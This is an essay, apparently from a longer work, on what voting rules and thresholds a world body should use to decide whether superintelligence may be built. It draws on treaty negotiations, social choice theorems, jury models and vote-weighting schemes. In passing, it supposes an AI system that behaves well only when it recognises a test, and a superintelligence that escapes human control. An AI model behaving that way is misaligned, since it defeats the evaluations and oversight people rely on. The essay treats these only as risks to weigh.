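The recent talks on autonomous weapons show how much power a consensus rule gives a determined objector. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Its members met in Geneva in November 2026, after seven countries proposed negotiating rules for weapons that can kill without human control. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were members of the convention, they made up 77% of its membership, enough for a three-quarters majority.

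Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The states then agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, without settling whether it would be binding.

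Løvold writes for a newsletter published by a group that wants a treaty, and not everyone saw the result as a failure. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. Still, the episode shows how a conference can reach consensus by removing whatever its members disagree about. Governments voting on superintelligence could likewise agree unanimously that developers must act "responsibly" and leave open whether anyone may build it.

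The talks on a plastics treaty didn't produce even a weak agreement. Delegates from 183 countries met in Geneva from 5 to 15 August 2025, after failing to finish a treaty in South Korea the previous year, and failed again. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) records that their draft rules of procedure included a provision for voting when consensus fails, but it was still in brackets, meaning the delegates had not agreed to use it. The same committee had elected some of its officers by vote in 2023. ICLRC's *Negotiations Through the expert's perspective* says 120 countries proposed that once there is a treaty, its members should be able to decide by a two-thirds majority if all efforts at consensus failed, but a group of like-minded states resisted.

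The plastics treaty talks will resume in Nairobi in March 2027. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that about 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. The chair has written a guide for negotiators with optional wording that would leave production out of the treaty. One environmental lawyer said it "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". The chair replied that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty. Under a consensus rule, he has little choice but to try to win over the states most willing to walk away, no matter how many others want a stronger treaty.

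Climate conferences have sometimes dealt with objectors by ignoring them. In Cancún in December 2010, Bolivia objected repeatedly to the final texts, and its ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that consensus requires the absence of any explicit objection. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa, declared the texts adopted anyway. Third World Resurgence reported her saying that one delegation's objection did not amount to a lack of consensus. Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, judged that this stretched the meaning of "consensus" further than ever before in the UN climate talks.

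Two years later, in Qatar, the conference overruled Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. They retaliated in June 2013 by blocking one strand of the next talks, in Bonn, and demanding clearer rules for making decisions. The Moscow Times (2013) quoted the Russian delegate as saying, "Our process is very sick." He may have been right. If a chair can disregard one objection, it's unclear how many objections would block a decision and whether it matters which states make them.

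The UN climate conferences have never settled whether everyone should have to agree, because their members never adopted a voting rule. One reason, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, was that donor countries, especially the United States and France, insisted on consensus for financial decisions, while developing countries wanted to put them to a vote. *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny* (Petri and Karlas, 2025) considers a change to majority voting highly unlikely, since any significant reform would itself need consensus.

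At the COP 31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, the president gavelled through only the decisions that had consensus, and the main agreement collapsed on 22 November 2026, two days after the talks were due to end. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries, and a European delegate would no doubt dispute their account. If they are right, the threat to block came from the side that wanted stronger action. The conference also postponed several items to its next session, including the question of how it should make decisions.

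Letting the chair interpret consensus would be dangerous in a decision about superintelligence. If Bolivia had been objecting to building superintelligence, overruling it would have exposed Bolivians to a risk of death that their government had explicitly refused on their behalf. But if every objection counted, any state willing to object openly would have a veto. The founding agreement would have to define exactly what counts as an objection and bar the chair from overruling one.

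### Does every state want a ban?

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, is more hopeful about agreement. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 RUSI commentary, he argues that all governments should, in principle, be able to agree on a prohibition. He reasons that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, that would strip all states of their sovereignty and that could wipe out humanity.

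This is partly right, since oil producers expect to profit from plastic and military powers expect to use autonomous weapons, but no government expects to profit from human extinction. But Browne's conclusion depends on every government accepting that nobody could control superintelligence. A government that trusted its own companies to control it might expect an enormous advantage over its rivals. Another might consider the danger remote and resent giving up the medicines and economic growth that superintelligence could bring. Even a government that shared all of Browne's fears could refuse to sign because it expected others to cheat or wanted to be paid for its signature.

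Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil first, without waiting for every state to agree, and then build a coalition of states to work towards a global ban. This seems wise, because a coalition can start without the most reluctant governments and put pressure on them later. If the ban required the agreement of all 193 states, a single government could block it.

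## How high should the bar be when one mistake cannot be undone?

Simple majority is at the opposite end of the scale from unanimity, and no other threshold has a better mathematical case. But that case assumes that wrongly building superintelligence and wrongly refusing to build it are equally bad. Anyone who thinks one mistake is worse has a reason to want a different threshold, and simple mathematics shows how different it should be.

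### The case for a simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, so it makes no difference who cast which ballot. It must treat both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. And it must respond to votes, so a new vote for an option never hurts it and breaks a tie in its favour. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues describe the theorem as the foundation for voting systems that treat voters and candidates equally.

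Every other rule breaks at least one condition. Weighted voting treats voters unequally. A rule that gave victory to the side with fewer votes would treat all voters and both options equally, but gaining votes could make a side lose. A two-thirds rule treats the options unequally, because one side needs two-thirds of the votes and the other needs only a little more than one-third.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, May's result is an early characterisation theorem, a proof that exactly one procedure satisfies a list of plausible conditions. Such a proof doesn't show whether the conditions are right for a particular vote. For superintelligence, the doubtful condition is equal treatment of the options, because the world can reverse a refusal next year but may never be able to reverse a permission. Someone who thinks this difference should affect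 the rule rejects that condition and can consistently want a higher bar.

The other main argument for simple majority is the Rae-Taylor theorem. Rae found that a simple majority most often gives voters the result they want, and this holds even when they aren't equally likely to favour and to oppose a proposal. For every possible set of ballots, siding with the larger camp satisfies more voters than siding with the smaller one, so it also does so on average, however likely each set is.

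Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, show how badly a two-thirds rule can do by this measure. Suppose a very large number of people each have a 60% chance of favouring any given proposal. Almost every proposal then wins about 60% of the votes and fails, so each person gets the result they want only 40% of the time. They would do better to toss a coin. Nakada and colleagues also prove that if the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only rule treating all voters alike that avoids this danger whatever the pattern of preferences. If the number is even, a tie is possible and no such rule exists. (The UN has 193 members, but a single abstention would leave an even number.)

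The theorem depends on the assumption, stated by Nakada and colleagues, that each person gains as much from a welcome result as they lose from an unwelcome one. That may be close enough for a parliament that votes on hundreds of bills, where the same person wins some and loses others of similar size. According to the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule*, Rousseau wanted more than a bare majority for all important decisions unless they were urgent. His advice doesn't settle this case, because people who want superintelligence soon would say the decision is both important and urgent.

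### Votes as interests

Suppose each voter knows how superintelligence would affect them and votes accordingly. If somebody builds it, each supporter gains *b* and each opponent loses *h*. If nobody does, everyone stays as they are. When a share *s* of the voters is in favour, the average effect of building is *sb* − (1 − *s*)*h*. This is above zero only if

*s* > *h*/(*b* + *h*).

If each opponent would lose as much as each supporter would gain, the bar should be 50%, as in the Rae-Taylor theorem. If each opponent would lose nine times as much as each supporter would gain, it should be 90%.

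The formula also works backwards, so any threshold implies a judgment about how large the losses are relative to the gains. Two-thirds is the right threshold if an opponent's loss is twice a supporter's gain, and 85% is right if the loss is between five and six times the gain. Unanimity is right only if no benefit to others, however great, could make up for one person's loss, which is roughly the view of the taxi passenger who refuses to jump the bridge.

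The same calculation gives the threshold for a ban. If building does more good than harm only when over 90% of voters favour it, then 10% of the votes should be enough to forbid it. This is the 90% permission rule in different words, though a conference would surely find it strange to let a tenth of its members impose a ban. Someone who believes that the losses are nine times the gains and also wants to require a two-thirds majority for a global ban on superintelligence is contradicting themselves.

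A large loss doesn't always mean a high threshold, since the gains can be large too. For a dying patient whose only hope is a cure that superintelligence would bring, *b* is a life. If every supporter were in that position and every opponent also had a life to lose, the formula would return to one half. Real voters vary, so the formula needs the average gain and the average loss, and a yes-or-no ballot reveals neither. (Whether votes could carry more weight when more is at stake is a separate problem.)

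A deeper difficulty is that superintelligence wouldn't divide people neatly into winners and losers. If it killed everyone, its supporters would die too, and if it cured cancer, its opponents would presumably accept the cure. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen rather than who would benefit. Some conflicts of interest remain, such as those between the old and the young, investors and the workers they might replace, or a leading AI power and its rivals. The formula applies to those conflicts, but it misdescribes a vote in which two people with the same interests disagree about the danger.

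### A supermajority for the sky

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman derives a supermajority rule for a technology that one state can impose on all the others. He considers geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. It would cost around $8 billion a year, so a country with a medium-sized economy could afford to do it alone. That country would be a "free driver", giving everyone more cooling than most of them want, which is the opposite of climate policy's usual problem of free riders, who leave others to pay for cutting emissions.

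In Weitzman's model, each nation has a preferred amount of cooling. Each of its citizens loses *λ* for every unit above that amount and 1 − *λ* for every unit below it. Weitzman sets *λ* above one half because he regards too much geoengineering as more dangerous than too little. If states act alone, the world gets the amount preferred by the state that wants the most cooling, because the others can't easily counteract it. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that this state may want more cooling just because its climate is hotter, without having made any mistake.

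If the level of cooling rises slightly, people who already have as much as they want, or more, lose *λ* each, and people who want more gain 1 − *λ* each. By the same arithmetic as before, the increase is worthwhile only if the share who want more is above *λ*. Weitzman therefore proposes requiring at least a share *λ* of the votes to raise the level but only 1 − *λ* to lower it. He proves that the amount with the smallest total loss is the one that no rival proposal can defeat under this rule.

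He suggests *λ* = 3/4, which treats a unit too much as three times as bad as a unit too little. Three-quarters of the votes could then raise the level and one-quarter could lower it. He admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary and says a more cautious person might choose four-fifths and a less cautious one two-thirds.

Suppose five equal countries want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. If the country that wants 10 acts alone, everyone gets 10 units and the total loss is 25.5. Four of the five support going from 0 to 1, which is enough under Weitzman's rule. Only three (60%) support going on to 2, which is not enough. Only one (20%) wants to go back to 0, which is less than the quarter needed to lower the level. The group stops at 1, where the total loss is 3.75, the lowest possible.

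Weitzman acknowledges that he had to assume a lot, including that every nation has the same *λ* and that nations differ only in the amount they prefer. He also assumes that losses rise linearly, so the tenth unit too many does no more harm than the first. He asks whether his proposal is naive and answers "almost surely yes". He has no good answer to why states would join a body that could outvote them, though he hopes they would agree on *λ* early, before they knew which side they would be on.

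Parts of the model apply well to superintelligence, where one actor could also decide for everybody and many people regard wrongly going ahead as much worse than wrongly holding back. But geoengineering can be scaled back. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two, and then the effect wore off. Weitzman's rule lets a quarter of the voters reduce the level of geoengineering, which protects them if an earlier vote turns out badly. Even a unanimous vote could not stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

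Straight-line losses also poorly describe a technology that might be harmless up to some point and lethal just beyond it. Weitzman thinks free-driver problems may be slightly easier to solve than cutting emissions, because states don't first have to agree on who pays. That advantage would probably disappear with superintelligence, because a country that gave up a lead in AI would want something in return, and states would then have to agree on who pays.

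His rule fits a limit on computing power better than it fits a single vote on superintelligence. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An assembly could require three-quarters of the votes to raise that limit and one-quarter to lower it. It could then raise the limit in small steps, with a chance to go back after each. This works as long as people can control every system below the limit. Nobody knows how high the limit can go before that stops being true, and a quarter of the assembly might vote to lower it one step too late.

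### Votes as evidence

Now suppose everyone wants to build superintelligence if it would be safe and not otherwise. Each vote is then an estimate of whether it would be safe, and opponents have read the evidence differently.

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right when each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and voters' errors are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group becomes, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and about 99.8% in a group of 193. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that slightly favours the truth, so the more votes there are, the more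 likely it is that most of them are right.

But Condorcet's theorem doesn't give the right threshold when one error is worse than the other. To find that threshold, let *q* now stand for the chance that a voter is right, whether the system is safe or dangerous.

If *q* is 60%, a yes vote is 1.5 times as likely when the system is safe as when it is dangerous. In general the ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*). A no vote counts equally strongly the other way, so it cancels a yes. With *k* votes in favour out of *n*, the margin is *k* − (*n* − *k*), or 2*k* − *n*. If safe and dangerous seemed equally likely before the vote, the odds in favour of safety afterwards are

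(*q*/(1 − *q*))^(2*k* − *n*).

Let *C* be the cost of wrongly approving a dangerous system and *B* the cost of wrongly refusing a safe one. Approval has the lower expected cost when the odds of safety are greater than *C*/*B*. Taking logarithms gives the condition

*k* > *n*/2 + ln(*C*/*B*) / (2 ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))).

Suppose 193 governments vote independently, each is right 60% of the time, and a wrong approval is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Approval then needs only 106 votes, or 55%. With 105 votes, the odds that the system is safe are 985 to 1, just short of the 1,000 to 1 required. With 106, they are above 2,200 to 1. Under this rule, the governments would approve a safe system about 93% of the time and a dangerous one about once in 50,000 global votes. If they voted every year for fifty years, with fresh errors each time, the risk of approving a dangerous system at least once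 would rise to one in a thousand.

If votes represent interests, the same ratio of 1,000 leads to a threshold of 99.9%. This is much higher than the threshold for votes that represent judgments of the evidence, because an outvoted opponent with a real interest at stake still suffers the loss, whereas one who misjudged the evidence loses nothing when the majority is right. In the example, the 87 governments that vote no are therefore not harmed by the decision if the system is safe.

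Raising the cost ratio from one thousand to one million raises the bar only from 106 votes to 114, because the formula uses the ratio's logarithm. With the ratio at one thousand, starting from a 1% chance of safety instead of an even chance raises the bar from 106 to 111. The voters' accuracy matters far more when it is close to 50%.

| Chance that each voter is right | Votes needed out of 193 | Share |
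|---|---|---|
| 51% | 183 | 95% |
| 52% | 140 | 73% |
| 55% | 114 | 59% |
| 60% | 106 | 55% |
| 70% | 101 | 52% |

These figures are for independent voters and a cost ratio of 1,000. At exactly 50% accuracy, the votes carry no information, so no number of them would justify approval.

### Margins and percentages

In the formula for the odds, only the margin matters, not the number of voters. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, concludes that a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. He argues that if votes are evidence, a rule should require a fixed margin rather than a fixed percentage.

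Requiring a high percentage of yes votes can even defeat its own purpose. If each of the 193 governments is right 60% of the time, about 116 will recognise a safe system. A two-thirds rule requires 129, so the world would refuse a safe system about 97% of the time. List proves that adding voters would make this worse, because the share of yes votes would settle ever more closely around 60%. He accepts that there may be other reasons for a percentage rule, such as protecting minorities. Those reasons apply when votes express interests, but they don't make the group better at finding out whether the system is safe.

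The margin is no longer a reliable guide if voters are better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose governments are eager for the benefits, so each votes yes 80% of the time if the system is safe and 40% if it is dangerous. They are still right more often than not in both cases. But a vote of 106 to 87 in favour is overwhelming evidence of danger, because a safe system should have won about 154 votes and a dangerous one about 77. The bar rises to 123 votes, or 64%.

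Wary governments would instead lower the right bar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people find very specific truths hard to accept, and "this system will stay under human control whatever happens" is a very specific claim. Suppose each government would vote yes 30% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Then 32 yes votes out of 193 would be enough, since a dangerous system should get only about ten. With the same stakes and number of voters, the right bar could therefore be 17% or 64%, depending on how readily governments vote yes. A rule fixed in advance can't allow for this unless somebody knows how governments tend to vote, and governments that knew the rule would have good reason to vote differently.

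### When 193 votes contain 15 judgments

If all 193 independent voters in the main example said yes, the odds of safety would be about 10^34 to 1. Nobody is that sure of anything, which suggests that the voters are not independent.

Secret ballots wouldn't prevent shared mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake, because they have read the same reports, learned the same methods or heard the same witness. Few governments could test the system themselves, so most would rely on a handful of laboratories, safety institutes and published studies.

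Suppose the 193 governments get their advice from 15 separate groups of experts, each group is right 60% of the time, and every government votes as its advisers recommend. Even if all 193 vote in favour, the conference has learned only what 15 groups think, so the odds that the system is safe are 1.5^15, or 438 to 1. Those odds are too low to justify approval if approving a dangerous system does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. Out of every 439 such votes, approving every time would let through one dangerous system, a loss of 1,000, while refusing every time would block 438 safe ones, a loss of 438. The formula also rules out approval, because it requires at least 17 yes votes and there are effectively only 15 voters.

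So even a unanimous yes is not enough, and no threshold would work. With three more independent groups, a unanimous yes would be enough. More accurate groups would help more. If each of the 15 were right 75% of the time, 11 yes votes would be enough. The encyclopedia entry suggests that discussion before a vote usually makes people more accurate, but it also gives everyone the same evidence, which makes their votes less independent.

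The calculation with 15 groups may be too optimistic, because the groups could also share a source of error. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List examine this problem for courts, where every juror hears the same testimony. Adding jurors brings the verdict closer to the best reading of that testimony but can't correct the testimony. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared evidence on a system is misleading, for instance because the system behaved well only when it recognised a test. A unanimous vote of a million perfect readers would still leave the odds of safety at 19 to 1. Reaching 1,000 to 1 would require a chance of misleading evidence below one in a thousand, and adding voters doesn't lower that chance.

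### Voters who think about the rule

So far each voter has honestly reported what their own evidence suggests. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that honest reporting may be a mistake under unanimity, even for voters who care only about reaching the right verdict.

When conviction must be unanimous, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may still vote guilty. Her vote changes the result only if the other eleven jurors have all voted guilty, so she should ask what she would believe in that case. If eleven people who saw the same trial all thought he was guilty, their judgment would outweigh her doubt. But the other jurors may be reasoning the same way, in which case their votes contain less information than she supposes. In equilibrium, jurors with doubts vote guilty some of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that unanimity can then make both convicting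 the innocent and acquitting the guilty likely, and that enlarging the jury can increase the chance of convicting an innocent person.

Permitting superintelligence corresponds to convicting a defendant, since it is the decision the high bar is meant to make difficult. Suppose 15 governments vote under unanimity, each has independent evidence that is right 60% of the time, and they consider approving a dangerous system and refusing a safe one equally bad. If each votes according to its own evidence, the chance of approving a dangerous system is about one in a million. If each instead reasons, like the juror, that its vote matters only when all the others vote yes, a government whose own evidence points to danger still votes yes about 86% of the time. The chance of approving a dangerous system then rises to 28%, and the chance of refusing a safe one is 57%. Under a simple majority, the chance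 of each error would be only 21%.

The later paper *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term "jury paradox" for a related result, that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not shrink to zero as the jury grows. How high that chance stays depends on how bad the jurors think each error is. If 193 independent governments all believed that a wrong approval was 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the same model would put their chance of approving a dangerous system below one in a billion, but they would approve a safe one only about once in a million votes. For governments that take the danger seriously, unanimity therefore fails mainly by refusing safe systems. The risk of wrong approvals is greatest among governments that think the two errors are about equally bad, and opponents of superintelligence would most want a strict rule to restrain those governments.

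There are good reasons to doubt that governments would reason this way. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real trials to the model, the possibility of a mistrial and a limited chance for jurors to talk. With either feature, honest voting can be stable, and unanimity then does better than any other rule. The argument from mistrials doesn't carry over easily to a vote on superintelligence, because a hung jury leads to a new trial, whereas a failed vote leaves the default in place. The argument from discussion carries over more easily, since governments would certainly confer before they voted. Feddersen is less optimistic, and remarks in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought.

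Governments also vote with an audience in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that even a slight wish to express an honest opinion can outweigh strategic reasoning when one vote is unlikely to decide the result. A minister who approved a system that her own experts called dangerous would find it hard to defend her vote at home by saying she assumed everyone else knew better. Strategic voting is probably a smaller problem here than shared evidence, but it does mean that a stricter rule is not necessarily safer.

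### The missing numbers

The right threshold depends on quantities that nobody can measure, and which of them matters most depends on what the votes represent.

If votes are interests, the threshold depends almost entirely on how the losses compare with the gains. About 60 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people, or thirteen times as many. With thirteen as the ratio of *h* to *b*, the formula for interests gives a threshold of 93%. Somebody who also counts the people who might live in later centuries could easily reach a ratio of a million, which would raise the threshold to near unanimity. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology could therefore still be unable to agree on the rule if only one of them counts future people.

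If votes are evidence, that dispute hardly matters. With 193 independent voters who are right 60% of the time, a ratio of thirteen requires 100 votes and a ratio of a million requires 114. The voters' accuracy and the number of separate judgments they have made matter more. We have no track record for estimating either, because nobody has built a superintelligence and found out which experts were right. Experts could be tested on smaller questions, such as whether next year's model will behave as its makers predict, but those who answer correctly might still be wrong about a system far more capable than any they have seen.

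A real vote would mix judgments about safety with interests. A government might vote yes because it thought the system was safe, because it wanted the money, or both, and its ballot wouldn't show which. This is a reason to hold two votes. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence similarly treats scientific consensus and public buy-in as separate conditions. Separate groups of experts, sharing as few sources as possible, could first vote on whether the system is safe, with a fixed margin required for approval. If they approved it, governments or citizens could vote on whether they wanted it, with a supermajority required to protect the people with most to lose. The weak point is the choice of experts. A government that wants the technology will be tempted to appoint people who expect it to be safe, and their votes would then reflect its interests while being presented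 as evidence of safety.

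## Should states be counted, or people, or both?

Two-thirds of the world's states can contain less than a tenth of its people. The UN has 193 members, so two-thirds is 129. The 129 least populous members have about 727 million people in total, according to 2026 figures on Worldometer, a website that republishes UN population estimates. That is 8.8% of humanity, or about half the population of India.

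With one vote each, those 129 states could adopt a global verdict even if every other state opposed it. The 65 smallest could block one, though together they have 78 million people, fewer than Germany. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Transforming the United Nations System*, made the same calculations with older data, found that the two groups had 8% and just under 1% of the population, and called the arrangement absurd.

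These are extreme cases, since the 129 include Switzerland, Cuba, Rwanda, Israel and Singapore, which rarely agree on anything important. But the arithmetic isn't purely theoretical, because somebody who wanted to buy a blocking minority would start with the smallest and poorest members.

### One vote for each state

The legal argument for equal votes is that no state has authority over another, so none should have a larger say in decisions that bind them all. A practical argument is that a ban would need the cooperation of small states as well as large ones. Governments would have to carry out the verdict by passing laws, admitting inspectors and closing data centres, and a company that couldn't build superintelligence in one country might move to another. A small country may not have enough electricity for the largest data centres today, but it could build power stations if the reward were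 big enough.

Giving states equal votes also protects small peoples. Eleven Pacific island states, from Fiji down to Tuvalu, together have 2.8 million inhabitants. In a count of people they would have 0.03% of the votes, and no government would need to consider what they wanted. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *The General Assembly*, argue for weighted votes instead, but they accept that the present system has sometimes given a stronger voice to peoples who might not normally be heard.

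The main objection to giving each state one vote is that people in small states get a much larger share of a vote than people in large ones. India has 1.48 billion people and Tuvalu has 9,362, so each Tuvaluan's share is about 158,000 times as large as each Indian's. The number of states is also partly an accident. As Lopez-Claros and colleagues point out, Czechoslovakia's one vote in the General Assembly became two when the country split in 1993. If India's 28 states became independent, they would have 28 votes, although the same people would face the same danger from superintelligence.

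Equal votes also don't always keep small states independent of large ones. During the UN's first decade, the United States and its allies in Europe and Latin America easily made up more than half of the members, and the Soviet Union relied on its veto in the Security Council. Lopez-Claros and colleagues suspect that the great powers may have chosen equal votes deliberately, to keep the General Assembly weak. If so, the Assembly is a poor precedent for a binding verdict.

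### One vote for each person

The case for counting people rests on the idea that everyone's life matters equally. If superintelligence killed everybody, a person in India would lose as much as a person in Tuvalu, and India has far more people. The earlier formula for votes that express interests also requires counting people, because it adds up each person's gains and losses.

The case for counting people is weaker if votes are evidence about whether superintelligence would be safe. With votes in proportion to population, India's government would have 158,000 times as many votes as Tuvalu's, but it doesn't make 158,000 times as many independent judgments. A standard measure of how concentrated votes are is one divided by the sum of the squares of each voter's share. By that measure, 193 governments with votes in proportion to population are equivalent to only about 14 equal voters. Counting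 people is therefore better suited to deciding whether the world wants superintelligence than whether a particular system is safe.

Counting people also shifts the power to block a decision from many small states to two large ones. India has 17.8% of the world's people and China 17.0%, so if both refused, the other 191 states would have only 65.2% of the votes, just short of two-thirds. Under a simple majority, the governments of India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could decide the matter by themselves, since these seven countries have 51% of the world's people.

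The most serious objection is that governments would cast these votes. Under this rule, China's leaders would cast 1.4 billion votes on behalf of people who have no competitive national elections in which to remove them for choosing badly. The argument from equal exposure implies that these people have a right to be heard, but it is doubtful that giving their government more votes honours that right.

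Giving population-weighted votes only to elected governments is no better, because people who already have no say at home would have almost none in the global decision, though superintelligence would be just as dangerous for them. Elections solve only part of the problem anyway, because an elected government still casts all of its people's votes the same way, including those of citizens who disagree.

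### Weight and power

A state's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power*, a blog post about the American Electoral College, describes a hypothetical country with three states, where Alpha and Beta have 49 votes each and Gamma has 2. A proposal needs 51 votes, so any two states can pass it and no state can pass it alone. Gamma therefore has exactly as much influence as Alpha.

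The Banzhaf index measures this as the probability that a voter's ballot decides the result if every other voter independently votes yes or no with equal probability. Alpha's ballot is decisive when Beta and Gamma disagree, which happens half the time, so its index is 1/2. By the same reasoning, Beta and Gamma each have an index of 1/2.

Changing the threshold can change the answer completely, even if the weights stay the same.

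| Votes needed out of 100 | Alpha (49 votes) | Beta (49 votes) | Gamma (2 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 67 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If passing requires 67 votes, Alpha and Beta must both vote yes, and Gamma's two votes never change the result. If it requires 100, each state has a veto, but its vote is decisive only when the other two vote yes.

Even under a simple majority, a small state can have votes but no power. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three can win, so those three have equal power. The fourth can never change the result, because even the 12-vote member would lose 14 to 15 with only its support.

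So governments can't sensibly agree on weights first and leave the threshold for later. The index assumes that each government is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, which isn't how governments vote. It measures the influence that the rule itself gives each member, without accounting for which members tend to vote together.

### Penrose's square root

In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose concluded that, for every citizen of the world to have the same power, each country's votes should be in proportion to the square root of its population rather than to the population itself.

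He treats a world vote as having two stages. Citizens first decide how their own country will vote, and the country then casts its votes in the world body. A citizen affects the outcome only if their ballot decides the national result and their country's votes decide the world result.

Take the national stage first. If *n* citizens vote independently, each with an even chance of saying yes, the chance that one ballot is decisive is about

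√(2/(π*n*)).

A ballot has about an 8% chance of being decisive with 100 voters and about a 0.8% chance with 10,000. A hundredfold increase in voters makes each ballot only ten times less likely to be decisive because the typical gap between yes and no votes grows with the square root of *n*, the number of voters. A larger electorate is therefore more likely to split almost evenly in percentage terms.

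At the world stage, if there are many countries and none dominates, a country's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to its number of votes, *w*. Multiplying the two stages gives each citizen a power proportional to

*w*/√*n*.

Citizens of every country have the same voting power only if each country's voting weight, *w*, is proportional to the square root of its population, √*n*. If *w* were proportional to *n* instead, a citizen of a country with a hundred times as many people would have ten times as much power.

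The rule reduces the ratio of India's votes to Tuvalu's from about 158,000 to 1 to about 397 to 1. India and China together would have about 9% of the world's votes instead of 35%. The eighteen most populous states have two-thirds of all people but would have about a third of the votes, barely enough to block a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority.

Gelman and colleagues tested the rule's assumption that citizens vote like independent coin tosses and found it wrong. If it were true, the typical percentage margin would shrink in proportion to *n* raised to the power −0.5, making elections much closer in large places than in small ones. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power across the states was −0.16. In elections for American legislatures and European national parliaments, it was also closer to zero than to −0.5.

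California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so under Penrose's model its result should have been about six times less variable. It wasn't, because citizens don't make up their minds independently. A recession or a scandal moves millions of them in the same direction, and by about as much in a big state as in a small one. Gelman and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation in which they removed the national swings from real congressional district results and shuffled the districts at random into artificial states. Variability was then best described by the number of voters raised to the power −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that Penrose's model implies.

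If the margin doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, a ballot's chance of being decisive is inversely proportional to *n*, and votes in proportion to population are fair. The data suggest a similar relationship, with the chance inversely proportional to *n* to the power 0.9. Votes would then need to rise with *n* to the power 0.9, which gives India about 48,000 times as many votes as Tuvalu. This ratio is nearly a third of the ratio by population and about 120 times the ratio by square roots, though it extrapolates the finding far beyond the places it came from.

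*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* defends the standard indices with an experiment in which people traded votes in supervised online chat rooms. Two of the indices reflected participants' power, while their share of the votes did not. This doesn't contradict the election data, because the experiment concerns bargaining among members who control blocks of votes, and Penrose's error was in the earlier stage, where citizens decide how their country will vote.

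His rule also does nothing for people who can't vote freely at home. If a government ignores its citizens, they have no chance of deciding its vote, however much weight that vote carries. The square root may still be a reasonable compromise between large and small states, but its supporters would have to defend it as a compromise, since the mathematics doesn't make it fair.

### Requiring two majorities

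The European Union counts both states and people. Its Council, where ministers from the member governments vote on laws, adopts about 80% of EU legislation by a double majority. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of the member states (15 out of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. The 55% requirement rises to 72% if the proposal doesn't come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief.

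To block a proposal on population grounds, a minority must also include at least four states. If only three vote against, the proposal passes even if they have more than 35% of the population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that this makes it harder for a few large states to join together and stop everyone else.

Applied to the whole world, the same rule would require 107 states with 65% of the population. India and China together are so close to 35% that their ability to block a proposal by themselves might depend on which population estimates the conference used. Under the four-state condition, they would need two partners either way, and Nepal and Bhutan would be enough.

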